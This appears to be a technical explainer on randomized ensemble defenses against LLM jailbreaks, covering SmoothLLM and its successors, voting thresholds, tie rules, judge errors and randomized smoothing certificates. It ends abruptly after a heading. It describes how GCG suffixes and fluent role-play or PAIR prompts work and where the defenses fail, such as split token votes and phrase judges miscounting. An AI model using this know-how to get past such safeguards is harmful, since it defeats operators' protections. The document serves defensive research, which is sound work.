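# Aggregation rules and unprotected members in randomized ensemble defenses for language models

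## How a randomized ensemble defense works

A randomized ensemble defense makes several copies of each prompt sent to a language model, alters each copy at random, runs the copies through the model and combines the results into one answer. The approach descends from randomized smoothing, an image recognition technique that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted it to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*, and their method is the reference point for most of what follows. In a 2024 revision, they claimed the best results of any defense against four attacks. In the journal version (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025), they claim only "improved robustness" against the same four.

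The attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as bomb-making instructions. There are two broad kinds of jailbreak, and random edits work much better against one than the other.

### Optimized suffixes and fluent rewrites

An optimized suffix is a string of characters that an attacker appends to a harmful request. The best-known method for finding one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to open its reply with an agreeable phrase ("Sure, here is..."), because a model that has begun that way tends to continue. At each step, the algorithm uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements for individual tokens, the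 small units of text that a model reads. It then tests a random batch of these replacements and keeps the best one. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. Robey and colleagues count about 256,000 queries to the model for a single suffix with the default settings.

A fluent attack rewrites the request in ordinary language. It may set up a role-play, give the model a persona without rules, or present the request as part of a novel. People write many of these prompts by hand. In PAIR, a common automated version, a second language model drafts the prompt and revises it until the target complies. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a fluent attack as a prompt that reads as normal text and contains no short stretch whose removal would make it fail.

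The second condition explains why random edits help against suffixes. GCG optimizes one exact string and does not select for strings that still work after being altered. Changing a few characters gives the model different tokens from the ones the search found. The plain-language request before the suffix is still readable after a few typos, so the model sees a recognizably harmful question followed by junk and refuses. A role-play prompt also stays readable, but its readable text includes the attack.

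### The SmoothLLM procedure

SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. For each incoming prompt P it does the following:

1. It makes N copies of P and randomly alters q percent of the characters in each. *Insertion* adds a random character after each of the chosen positions. *Swap* replaces the characters at the chosen positions with random ones. *Patch* overwrites one unbroken run of characters.
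2. It sends every altered copy to the model and collects N responses.
3. A judge labels each response 1 (jailbroken) or 0 (not jailbroken).
4. It takes a vote over the labels.
5. It picks one response at random from those whose label agrees with the vote, and returns it to the user.

The defense edits the whole prompt because it has no information about whether the prompt contains a suffix or where one begins. The GCG prompts that Robey and colleagues built against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 96. Swapping at q = 10% therefore redraws 16 characters, of which about nine on average are in the suffix.

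If Q₁, ..., Q_N are the altered copies, LLM(Q) is the model's response to a copy and JB is the judge, then the vote V is

V = 1 if (1/N) · [JB(LLM(Q₁)) + ... + JB(LLM(Q_N))] > γ, and V = 0 otherwise.

The vote comes out as jailbroken when the share of jailbroken labels exceeds the threshold γ. Robey and colleagues set γ to 1/2 unless they state otherwise, which gives the majority rule. Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as safe. With N = 10, five jailbroken copies give V = 0 and six give V = 1. Raising γ makes a jailbroken verdict harder to reach.

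When V = 1, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken responses rather than blocking the prompt, so an attacker who wins the vote gets the harmful text. When V = 0, it returns a response that the judge labelled safe, which for a harmful request is normally a refusal.

In the GCG experiments, the judge was just a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and it labeled any response containing none of them a jailbreak. A helpful answer to a harmless question therefore also gets the label 1, the vote comes out as 1, and the user receives the answer as intended. But at high q the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and phrase-matching judges are known to score such replies as jailbreaks. For this reason, raising q sometimes increased the attack's measured success when there were few copies. For other attacks, Robey and colleagues used a language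 model as the judge.

Two further quantities recur throughout the subject. The per-copy failure rate p is the probability that one random copy of a given attack prompt still jailbreaks the model:

p = Pr[JB(LLM(Q)) = 1].

Robey and colleagues use α = 1 − p instead of p. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, across all prompts in a collection, that produce a jailbroken output.

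The ASR is an average over prompts, so it does not determine p for each prompt. Suppose single altered copies have an ASR of 40%. If every prompt in the collection has p = 0.4, a vote over many copies will usually come out safe. If instead 40% of the prompts have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, voting does not lower the ASR, because all copies of any one prompt agree.

### How fragile the suffixes are

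SmoothLLM is based on the observation that GCG suffixes break easily. Without a defense, they succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two openly available chat models. When Robey and colleagues altered a small percentage of the characters, q, the success rate fell by at least half at nearly every setting they tried. At q = 10%, it fell below 1% for some types of edit. These models and attacks date from 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

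The "below 1%" figure should be read with some caution, even for 2023. In the text, Robey and colleagues attribute it to insertion and patch edits, but in the chart's caption they attribute it to swaps. They also write in an appendix that they produced the chart by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies, so the bars may already include the benefit of the vote.

Another of their results suggests that single copies fail much more often than that. With two copies at q = 10%, the ASR on Vicuna was 13.9% for swaps, 19.1% for insertions and 39.8% for patches. A two-copy defense can return a jailbroken response only if at least one copy jailbreaks the model, and the chance of that is at most twice the per-copy failure rate, p. The average per-copy failure rate is therefore at least half of each figure, or about 7%, 10% and 20%. This calculation is not in the paper. A single edited copy is not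 a reliable defense against the suffixes, even though they are fragile, so the defense uses several.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, ran GCG and PAIR attacks against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how attack success declined as more characters were altered. Success fell gradually, with no abrupt cutoff, along a curve of the form a·e^(−bk) + c, where k is the number of altered characters and c is a floor that further edits do not remove. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fit was 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. That fit gives a success rate of about 30% with no edits, 4% after six and 2% after ten.

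Their explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each edit has the same independent chance r of hitting one of them, the chance that k edits all miss is (1 − r)^k, which decays exponentially as k grows. The fitted curve corresponds to an r of roughly 31%. For PAIR prompts, the decline was generally slower and the floor higher, as expected if the attack depends on the prompt's meaning.

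Robey and colleagues' own comparison shows the same gap. On a standard set of harmful requests, with ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG on Vicuna from 58% to 1%. It cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. The defense therefore reduces the success of fluent attacks such as PAIR, but how much depends heavily on the model.

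On newer models and hand-written prompts, even that partial benefit is hard to find. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and tried them on six recent open-weight models. The mean ASR was 13.33% without a defense and 15.17% with SmoothLLM (ten copies, swaps, q = 10%). Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, which left the defense nothing to improve. Of the other two, Granite 4.1 went from 56% to 49%, a difference well within chance, and Phi-4 went from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the typos make prompts less like the text that developers trained the model to refuse. A single significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. The evidence that it gave no clear protection is stronger, particularly as nobody had tuned these prompts against the defense.

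Raising q has a drawback, because the edits also damage harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and patch edits at only q = 5%.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but has a language model rewrite each copy, for example by summarizing it, translating it or correcting its spelling. Spelling correction tends to break a GCG suffix but barely changes a PAIR prompt, whereas a summary may drop the fictional frame that the PAIR prompt relies on. Ji and colleagues reported strong results against both kinds of attack. In Pratap and colleagues' test, however, a vote over seven such rewrites had a mean ASR of 16%, again no better than no defense.

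### Voting, drawing and stacking

SmoothLLM takes a vote over copies of one prompt. These copies are its members, and they differ only in their random edits. They all go through the same model, and each one counts toward every answer. Two other designs sound similar because they also combine several members, but they behave differently.

A randomized ensemble defense can draw one member at random and use only its output. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed training more than one image classifier and picking one at random for each input. They stress that this differs from voting, where the remaining classifiers have no effect once a majority agrees, because under a random draw each classifier keeps a fixed share of influence whatever the others do.

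*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) defines the design formally. The system picks classifier i with a fixed probability that does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot influence the choice. The expected accuracy on an input is the sum of the probabilities of the classifiers that get it right. With two equally likely classifiers, an attack that fools only one succeeds half the time. The paper uses "randomized ensemble" only for this design, which differs from SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM also picks at random in its last step, but only among responses that agree with the vote.

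The other design stacks different safeguards around one model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, study a stack of seven:

- a filter that flags text the model finds improbable
- a statistic that looks for odd tokens
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activations
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
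- a vote over character-swapped copies in the style of SmoothLLM

An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. Most of these members involve no randomness, and the last is itself an ensemble, so one ensemble can contain another. The layers run in sequence, so a layer that edits or adds to the prompt changes what later layers receive. Designers stack layers in the hope that safeguards built on different principles will miss different attacks.

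Some members will fail in any of these designs. How much protection remains depends on how many members must fail, and in what combination, before the aggregation rule gives the user the harmful output. It also depends on how the rule performs when one member is unprotected, meaning that it receives the full attack and does nothing to weaken it.

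## Majority, veto and threshold rules compared

For a fixed attack prompt, the copies differ only in their random edits, and the defense draws those edits independently for each copy. The judge's labels therefore behave like N flips of a biased coin that lands on "jailbroken" with probability p. If X is the number of jailbroken copies, the chance of getting exactly t of them is

Pr[X = t] = C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t),

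where C(N, t) is the number of ways of choosing t copies out of N.

Because X/N must strictly exceed γ for a jailbroken verdict, the smallest count that suffices is ⌊γN⌋ + 1, where ⌊γN⌋ means γN rounded down. The chance that the defended system returns a jailbroken response is the total probability of that count and every higher one:

D(p) = Pr[X = ⌊γN⌋ + 1] + ... + Pr[X = N].

Robey and colleagues prove the majority case by deriving the chance that the defense succeeds, meaning that at least half of the copies (rounded up) are safe. D(p) describes a single prompt. The defended system's ASR on a collection of prompts is the average of D(p) over those prompts. Because p varies between prompts, applying D to the average p generally gives the wrong answer.

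### One formula, several rules

Each common rule corresponds to a value of γ. The majority rule has γ = 1/2. The veto rule has γ = (N − 1)/N, so the system refuses the prompt if any copy refuses. At γ = 0, the prompt gets through if even one copy is jailbroken.

The table applies the formula to ten copies. The last column shows the chance of refusing a harmless prompt when the model wrongly refuses each edited copy 10% of the time. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

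| Rule (N = 10) | Jailbroken copies needed | D at p = 0.3 | D at p = 0.5 | D at p = 0.7 | Harmless prompt refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, no vote | 1 of 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Refuse only if all refuse (γ = 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | about 0% |
| Majority (γ = 1/2) | 6 | 0.047 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| Threshold γ = 0.7 | 8 | 0.0016 | 0.055 | 0.38 | 7% |
| Veto (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 65% |

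The majority rule makes the more common outcome among the randomly edited copies even more likely. At p = 0.3, it cuts the rate of harmful text from 30% for a single copy to under 5%. At p = 0.7, it raises the rate from 70% to 85%. As N grows, D(p) goes to 0 for every prompt with p below γ and to 1 for every prompt with p above it.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, shows how quickly the failure rate D(p) falls as the number of copies N grows. For p below the threshold γ, D(p) is at most e^(−2N(γ − p)²). Under the majority rule, this bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% with 26 copies at p = 0.2, but needs 231 copies at p = 0.4. Extra copies help a lot when the edits already break the attack most of the time, but many more are needed as p approaches the threshold.

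Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, use the same inequality to set a requirement on the edits. To keep the failure rate of a majority vote at or below ε, they require each copy to be safe with probability at least 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)). For ten copies and ε = 5%, the probability p that a copy fails can be at most 0.11. They call the bound tight, but it is quite conservative for ten copies, because the exact binomial sum stays below 5% up to a p of about 0.30.

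With few copies, the point where voting starts to do harm is also somewhat above γ. For ten copies, it is about 0.58 under the majority rule and 0.87 at γ = 0.7, because the strict inequality requires one more jailbroken copy than γN. Under the veto rule, voting never does harm, because D(p) is p^N, which cannot exceed p.

### What each rule costs on harmless prompts

The veto rule performs best throughout the failure columns, but it also refuses more harmless prompts than the other rules. Suppose the judge only detects refusals, so that an ordinary helpful answer gets the label 1. If the model wrongly refuses a copy of a harmless prompt with probability r, then each copy gets the label 1 with probability 1 − r, and the user receives an answer with probability D(1 − r). The function D therefore determines both how well the rule blocks attacks and how often it answers harmless prompts. A good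 rule keeps D(p) low for attacks and D(1 − r) high for ordinary prompts, so γ should lie between p and 1 − r.

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the majority rule falls well inside the gap. It stops 95% of the attacks and refuses about one harmless prompt in 600. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the gap runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so the majority rule falls outside it. A threshold of 0.8 falls inside, but ten copies are too few to separate the two cases, because 15% of the attacks still succeed and the defense refuses 26% of the harmless prompts. With 100 copies at the same threshold, both error rates drop below 1%. This kind of defense can therefore still work against a stubborn attack, but only if the operator raises the threshold and runs many more copies, and p stays clearly below 1 − r.

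The 65% in the table is the veto rule's wrong-refusal rate when every harmless prompt has the same r. The rate is lower if wrong refusals fall mostly on a few sensitive prompts, and it equals the average r in the extreme case where the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest. Ji and colleagues published figures that show how large this effect can be. They tested Erase-and-Check, a defense that removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and asks a language model whether each shortened version is harmful. In their setup, it checks 20 versions and refuses if the model flags any of them, which is a veto rule.

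On harmless instructions, this veto wrongly refused 17.5% with Vicuna as the checking model, 25.2% with Llama 2 and 3.1% with GPT-3.5. A filter that asked the same models about the prompt once refused 10.9%, 20.7% and 2.2%. Twenty independent checks at 10.9% each would have refused 90%. The real checks mostly erred on the same prompts, so the veto's refusal rate was only a few percentage points higher than that of one check, far less than the formula for independent checks predicts. The drawback is that the same attack prompts can likewise get past many copies.

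The veto design tends to be the safest and one of the least useful. In tests by Lin and colleagues on Vicuna, Erase-and-Check cut PAIR's attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 6%, far below any of the voting defenses they tried. The model's accuracy on InstructionFollow, a set of 541 prompts with checkable demands such as "use only lowercase letters", fell from 38.1% to 19.3%. SmoothLLM, a voting defense, had nearly the same accuracy, 19.8%, with a PAIR ASR of 52%. A lenient rule therefore does not guarantee a useful system, because damage to the copies can reduce usefulness as well as refusals.

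### Ties and the two-copy defense

Counting ties as safe has a large effect when N is small and even. With two copies, one jailbroken label is exactly half, so the vote comes out safe. The majority rule at N = 2 is therefore equivalent to a veto, since the defense fails only if both copies fail, and the failure rate is p².

This makes the benefit of extra copies uneven. At p = 0.3, the failure rate is 9% with two copies, 22% with three, 8% with four and 16% with five. Going from an even number of copies to the next odd number always makes a jailbreak more likely, because the attacker gets another try while the number of jailbroken copies needed stays the same. It also makes refusals of harmless prompts less likely. With r = 0.1, two copies refuse 19% of harmless prompts and three refuse 2.8%. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* (Floyed, 2024) reimplements SmoothLLM with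 the same strict majority but a default of three copies, so at p = 0.3 its default failure rate is more than twice that of the two-copy version.

Robey and colleagues present their two-copy results as the robustness gained from one extra query. On Vicuna, the ASR was 13.9% for swaps, 19.1% for insertions and 39.8% for patches. On Llama 2, the ASR of GCG fell from 52% to 3.1%, 2.8% and 11.0%, respectively. These results are surprisingly strong for a vote with N = 2, but they are easier to understand as the effect of a veto, because under the published tie rule an attack succeeds only if both copies fail. Each figure is therefore the average of p² over the prompts, where p is the probability that a single copy fails. The average of p must lie between that figure and its square root, which is a tighter constraint than a lower bound of half the figure. For Vicuna, this puts the single-copy ASR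 between 14% and 37% for swaps, between 19% and 44% for insertions, and between 40% and 63% for patches. A single patched copy may well have failed more often than not, and requiring both copies to fail supplied much of the protection.

This reading may conflict with another result that Robey and colleagues report, that with swaps and more than six copies, the ASR drops below 1% on both models. If that covers q = 10%, the two results for Vicuna are inconsistent. When the average of p² is 13.9%, ten copies under the majority rule must still leave an ASR of nearly 10%, however p varies between prompts. The results would be consistent if the two-copy run had broken ties at random, because the ASR would then equal the average p, and a majority vote over ten copies could reduce it from 13.9% to below 1%. But the released code, like the paper, counts a response as jailbroken only when the share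 of jailbroken copies is above 0.5. The bounds in the previous paragraph therefore depend on a tie rule that the experiment may not have followed.

The tie rule also helps to explain why SmoothLLM lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. On PIQA, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defense. With patch edits at q = 5%, it scored 58.0% with two copies, 64.4% with six, 67.0% with ten and 70.3% with 20. Robey and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better estimate of the majority. More copies cannot improve the answers themselves, because the vote is only over refusal labels and the user still gets the response to one randomly chosen damaged copy. But more copies can outvote stray refusals, whereas at N = 2 a single refusal is enough to veto an answer.

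A rough calculation supports this. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer and 20 copies outvote nearly all refusals, the ratio of 58.0 to 70.3 is (1 − r)², which gives an r of about 9%. If r were 9% for every question, though, six copies would already have scored close to 70%. The score climbed more slowly, which suggests that refusals cluster on certain questions. The remaining gap of 6.4 points, or 12.4 points with swaps (64.3%), comes at least partly from the model misreading the edited question, which a refusal vote cannot fix.

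### Why a defense with a judge takes a vote

It seems odd that SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken response when most copies are jailbroken, since a system that can recognize a harmful response could withhold it.

The phrase-matching judge detects only refusals, so a recipe for soup and a recipe for a bomb both get the label 1, or "jailbroken". The name is misleading because most ordinary answers also get this label. If the defense withheld every response labeled 1, it would answer almost nothing. Instead, the defense uses the model's refusals as evidence of harm. When most copies get an answer, it treats the request as harmless and returns an answer. Ji and colleagues make this explicit in their version, where the judge should return "accept" for every harmless prompt and "refuse" for every harmful one, and the vote decides whether to reject the input.

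This reasoning no longer holds with a harm classifier, a model that judges whether a response is dangerous. Harmless answers now get the label 0, so withholding every response labelled 1 loses nothing useful. Given a perfect classifier, the best policy is to return any response labelled 0 and to send a fixed refusal if there is none. No attack succeeds, harmless prompts are unaffected, and one copy is enough. With the same classifier, SmoothLLM's rule would usually send the user a response marked as dangerous for any prompt with p well above 1/2.

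This matters in practice because the judge that Robey and colleagues used for PAIR was Llama Guard, a classifier Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Their definition of the method uses a single function to cast the votes and score the final output. If the PAIR experiments followed that definition, the defense returned a response it had already labelled as jailbroken in every attack that still succeeded. Withholding those responses would have reduced the measured ASR to zero. However, the released code has only the phrase list, for both PAIR and GCG, so the experiments may have used the phrase list for voting and the classifier for scoring.

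Voting is easier to justify when the harm classifier is unreliable, because ten labels contain more information than one and a majority can outvote occasional false alarms. Even then, the defense should send a fixed refusal when the majority label is "jailbroken".

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how unreliable these classifiers are. It reports a test of Llama Guard 3 on a public collection of jailbreak prompts, each paired with the attacked model's response. The classifier caught 79 of 80 successful GCG attacks and all 179 successful attacks by random search, a method that tries random changes to a prompt and keeps those that help. It caught only 55 of 69 successful PAIR attacks. It also flagged 36 of the 54 failed attacks, but these were still attack prompts, so the result is little evidence of how often it would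 flag ordinary users' harmless questions. The 14 missed PAIR attacks are more worrying, because random edits also defend poorly against fluent attacks like these.

### How judge errors change the vote

The vote counts labels, so errors by the judge change the probability that enters the binomial formula. Suppose the judge gives the label 1 to a truly harmful response with probability s and to any other response with probability f. The chance that a copy gets the label 1 is then

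p′ = p·s + (1 − p)·f,

and the vote comes out as jailbroken with probability D(p′).

The errors matter a second time when the defense picks a response to return. After a jailbroken verdict, the response it picks is truly harmful with probability p·s/p′, because some of the responses with the label 1 are false alarms. After a safe verdict, it is harmful with probability p·(1 − s)/(1 − p′), because some with the label 0 are misses. The true rate of harmful output is therefore

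D(p′) · p·s/p′ + (1 − D(p′)) · p·(1 − s)/(1 − p′).

False alarms include the replies at high q in which the model complained about unrelated words. If an attack has p = 0.3 against ten copies, and 30% of the other copies draw such a complaint, then p′ is 0.51 and the measured failure rate rises from 4.7% to 40%. Much of that rise is measurement error, since many of the returned responses are only complaints. But the true rate of harmful output also rises, from 4.7% to about 24%, because the complaints add to the attack's votes, and when the attack wins the vote, the defense may return one of the harmful responses. The gibberish replies are therefore not just a scoring problem, since the defense itself gets weaker when its internal judge counts them as successful attacks.

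Misses have the opposite effect on the measurement. If the judge recognizes only 80% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, the same attack has a p′ of 0.24, and the vote is "jailbroken" only 1.6% of the time. The true rate of harmful output is about 9%, twice the rate with a perfect judge. Most of this output follows safe verdicts, when the defense occasionally returns a harmful response that it mistook for a refusal. An experimenter who scores the output with the same judge will report 1.6% and miss the other cases.

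The released SmoothLLM code can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. It searches the whole response for refusal phrases, including "As an", so a harmful answer that contains "As an example" counts as a refusal. The script then runs the same check on the returned response to compute the attack's success. It is unclear how often this happened, but using a separate judge for scoring would have kept the error out of the measurement.

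A fixed refusal also helps when the judge matches phrases. If the defense replaces every response judged safe with a stock sentence, it cannot leak a harmful response that the judge missed. But it would replace some good answers to harmless questions, because those can contain "As an example" too.

### Changing what the copies are

Under any of these rules, lowering p on attacks without raising r on ordinary prompts improves the defense against attacks without making it worse on ordinary prompts. Later designs have mostly tried to do this by changing the alterations while keeping the majority rule or something close to it.

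SemanticSmooth, the defense by Ji and colleagues, rewrites copies of a prompt in seven ways: summarizing, paraphrasing, translating, correcting the spelling, replacing words with synonyms, putting the verbs in the past tense and reformatting the text. In the published version (December 2025), choosing among these at random cut PAIR's attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna from 93.7% to 46.7%. Summarizing every copy cut it to 26.7%, while spelling correction alone cut it to 56.7%. The average over the seven kinds of rewrite was about 45%, close to the figure for the random mixture.

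We would expect this from the binomial formula. When each copy gets a random kind of rewrite, its failure rate is the average over the kinds, so weak rewrites raise it above the rate for strong rewrites alone. Variety among the members gives no protection of its own under a majority rule, because rewrites that leave the attack intact add votes for the attacker.

The full version of SemanticSmooth therefore trains a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. The training rewards refusals of attack prompts and correct answers to harmless ones. The network tends to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction or a change of tense for ordinary requests. This reduced PAIR's success rate to 22.0% and GCG's from 97.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 76.0% to 6.7%.

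In the 2024 version, Ji and colleagues trained the network on GCG and PAIR prompts, so good results against new prompts from those attacks are less impressive than good results against an unfamiliar attack would be. The reward is also calculated for each rewritten copy separately, ignoring the vote. For a vote over ten copies, lowering p from 0.6 to 0.4 cuts the failure rate from 63% to 17%, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 changes almost nothing, yet the reward for the second improvement is half that for the first. Training on the outcome of the vote would favor the changes that most reduce the failure rate, but Ji and colleagues chose the simpler reward because it needs less compute.

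Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, combines both kinds of alteration. It first makes random edits to characters or words, then has a language model rewrite the damaged copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations. The edits are meant to break the attack, but they also produce text unlike anything in the model's training. The rewrite is meant to restore normal prose without restoring the attack. The system then applies the majority rule, treating a tie as a refusal. If the vote is to accept, it returns the model's response to the original question; otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

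The table shows the main results for Vicuna, including those of RESTA, Hase and colleagues' defense. Each cell gives the figure without a defense, then with SmoothLLM, then with the new design. None of the attacks was tuned against a defense. Comparisons are safest within a row because the papers used different versions of Vicuna and different judges. Instruction accuracy was measured on InstructionFollow, which Hase and colleagues call IFEval.

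| Design | GCG ASR (%) | PAIR ASR (%) | Instruction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice (Ji and colleagues) | 97.3 / 2.7 / 4.0 | 93.7 / 50.0 / 22.0 | 46.8 / 18.7 / 44.2 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained choice (Lin and colleagues) | 95.2 / 8.6 / 0 | 98 / 52 / 20 | 38.1 / 19.8 / 36.7 |
| RESTA, noise level 1.0 (Hase and colleagues) | 94 / 7 / 2 | 84.1 / 65.8 / 30.4 | 47 / 24 / 27.5 |

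The rewriting defenses improve on SmoothLLM most clearly in usefulness. Both keep nearly all of the model's accuracy, while SmoothLLM's character edits remove close to half of it or more. Both also do much better against PAIR, though a fifth of the attacks still succeed.

Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that rewriting accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks, although they credit their method's advantage to its two stages. On Vicuna, 2.2% of GCG attacks and 22% of PAIR attacks succeeded against SemanticSmooth with a trained choice, which has no disruption stage, compared with 0% and 20% against the two-stage method. The difference was larger for AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that discovers and combines jailbreak strategies. It succeeded 80% of the time without a defense, 44% against SemanticSmooth and 38% against the two-stage method. Its success rate against the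 two-stage method was also 38% on Qwen2.5, a newer model.

Lin and colleagues also compared ten copies with two, for GCG on Llama 2. The ASR was at most 0.8% with ten copies and at most 1.0% with two, while the time per prompt fell from 7.7 to 1.6 seconds. They conclude that the number of copies matters little. The tie rule could also explain the result, because the two-copy version refuses unless both copies get an answer, which replaces the vote with a veto. The comparison covers only the ASR and running time, so it doesn't show how this change affected harmless prompts.

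### Voting on tokens instead of responses

RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) changes both how the copies are made and how they vote, and it needs no judge. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to the part that the user wrote. The model predicts the first token of the reply from each copy, and RESTA chooses the most common prediction. It appends that token to all ten copies and repeats the vote until it has chosen 20 tokens. The model then generates the rest of the reply without voting, using the prompt without noise and the 20 chosen tokens.

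Hase and colleagues apply the vote only to the opening of a reply because models tend to continue as they began. A reply that starts with an apology, for example, usually ends as a refusal. GCG exploits the same tendency.

Stronger noise makes RESTA safer but less useful. Against PAIR on Vicuna, raising the noise level from 0.4 to 1.0 cut the ASR from 50% to 30.4%, but instruction accuracy fell from 44.4% to 27.5%, not far above SmoothLLM's 24%. Against random search, a different type of noise cut the ASR from 96% to 44%. Hase and colleagues chose RESTA's settings separately for each attack but ran SmoothLLM with its defaults. This favors RESTA somewhat, because an operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come.

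One test of RESTA separated the token vote from the embedding noise by keeping the vote over 20 tokens and replacing the noise with character edits. The ASR on Vicuna was 44% for GCG and 63.4% for PAIR, compared with 7% and 65.8% for SmoothLLM, which votes over whole responses. The test used patches and insertions while SmoothLLM used swaps, so the results don't cleanly compare the voting methods. They do indicate that token voting alone doesn't explain RESTA's results and that the embedding noise matters a good deal.

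The binomial formula does not apply to this design, because the copies choose among many tokens and the winner may have far fewer than half the votes. Suppose six of ten copies begin a refusal, two each with "I", "Sorry" and "As", while the other four begin with "Sure". "Sure" wins, although most copies were about to refuse. An attack that pushes the model toward one fixed opening could benefit, since refusals can start in several ways and may split the vote. A majority vote over refusal labels would count the six refusals together and refuse the prompt.

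## What randomized smoothing proves about a vote

The binomial formula predicts a vote from p, but the attacker influences p by choosing the prompt. Randomized smoothing theory shows that an attack of bounded size can shift the vote shares by only a bounded amount, whatever model produces the votes.

### The theorem for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best-known version. They start with any classifier f, which takes a picture x and returns a class such as "hummingbird". To a computer, the picture is a list of numbers, one for each color value. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every number and returns the class that f gives most often:

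g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + η) = c].

Suppose f returns class A on the noisy picture with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g still returns A after any change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

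With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If color values run from 0 to 1, the answer stays the same even if an attacker changes one value by up to 0.64, or 100 values by up to 0.064 each (about 16 steps on the usual 0–255 scale). A closer vote of 0.6 to 0.4 gives a radius of only 0.13.

More noise enlarges the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right 67% of the time without an attack. At radius 3.0, they used more noise and certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

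Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that the theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. If a smoothed chatbot wrongly complies with a harmful request, a certificate can apply to that mistake too.

### Why the theorem holds

The original picture x and the attacked picture x + δ each produce a cloud of noisy pictures. When δ is small compared with σ, the clouds largely overlap. The classifier receives only the noisy picture, so it treats a picture in the overlap the same way whichever cloud it came from.

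With two classes, the exact bound follows in four steps:

1. Fix a change δ. Assume only that f labels at least a share p_A of the cloud around x as A.
2. Among all classifiers that satisfy this, find the one that gives A the smallest share of the cloud around x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, this worst classifier uses the label A for the noisy pictures that are most typical of x relative to x + δ.
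3. With Gaussian noise, those pictures fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x in the direction of the attack.
4. The attack moves the center of the cloud toward the boundary by the size of δ, written ‖δ‖. This reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That is R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

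In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of size 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote.

The worst classifier in step 2 can exist, so no larger radius holds for every classifier with the same p_A and p_B. A particular model may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues construct a model whose vote no change to the input can overturn, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius for it.

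### What a finite vote can certify

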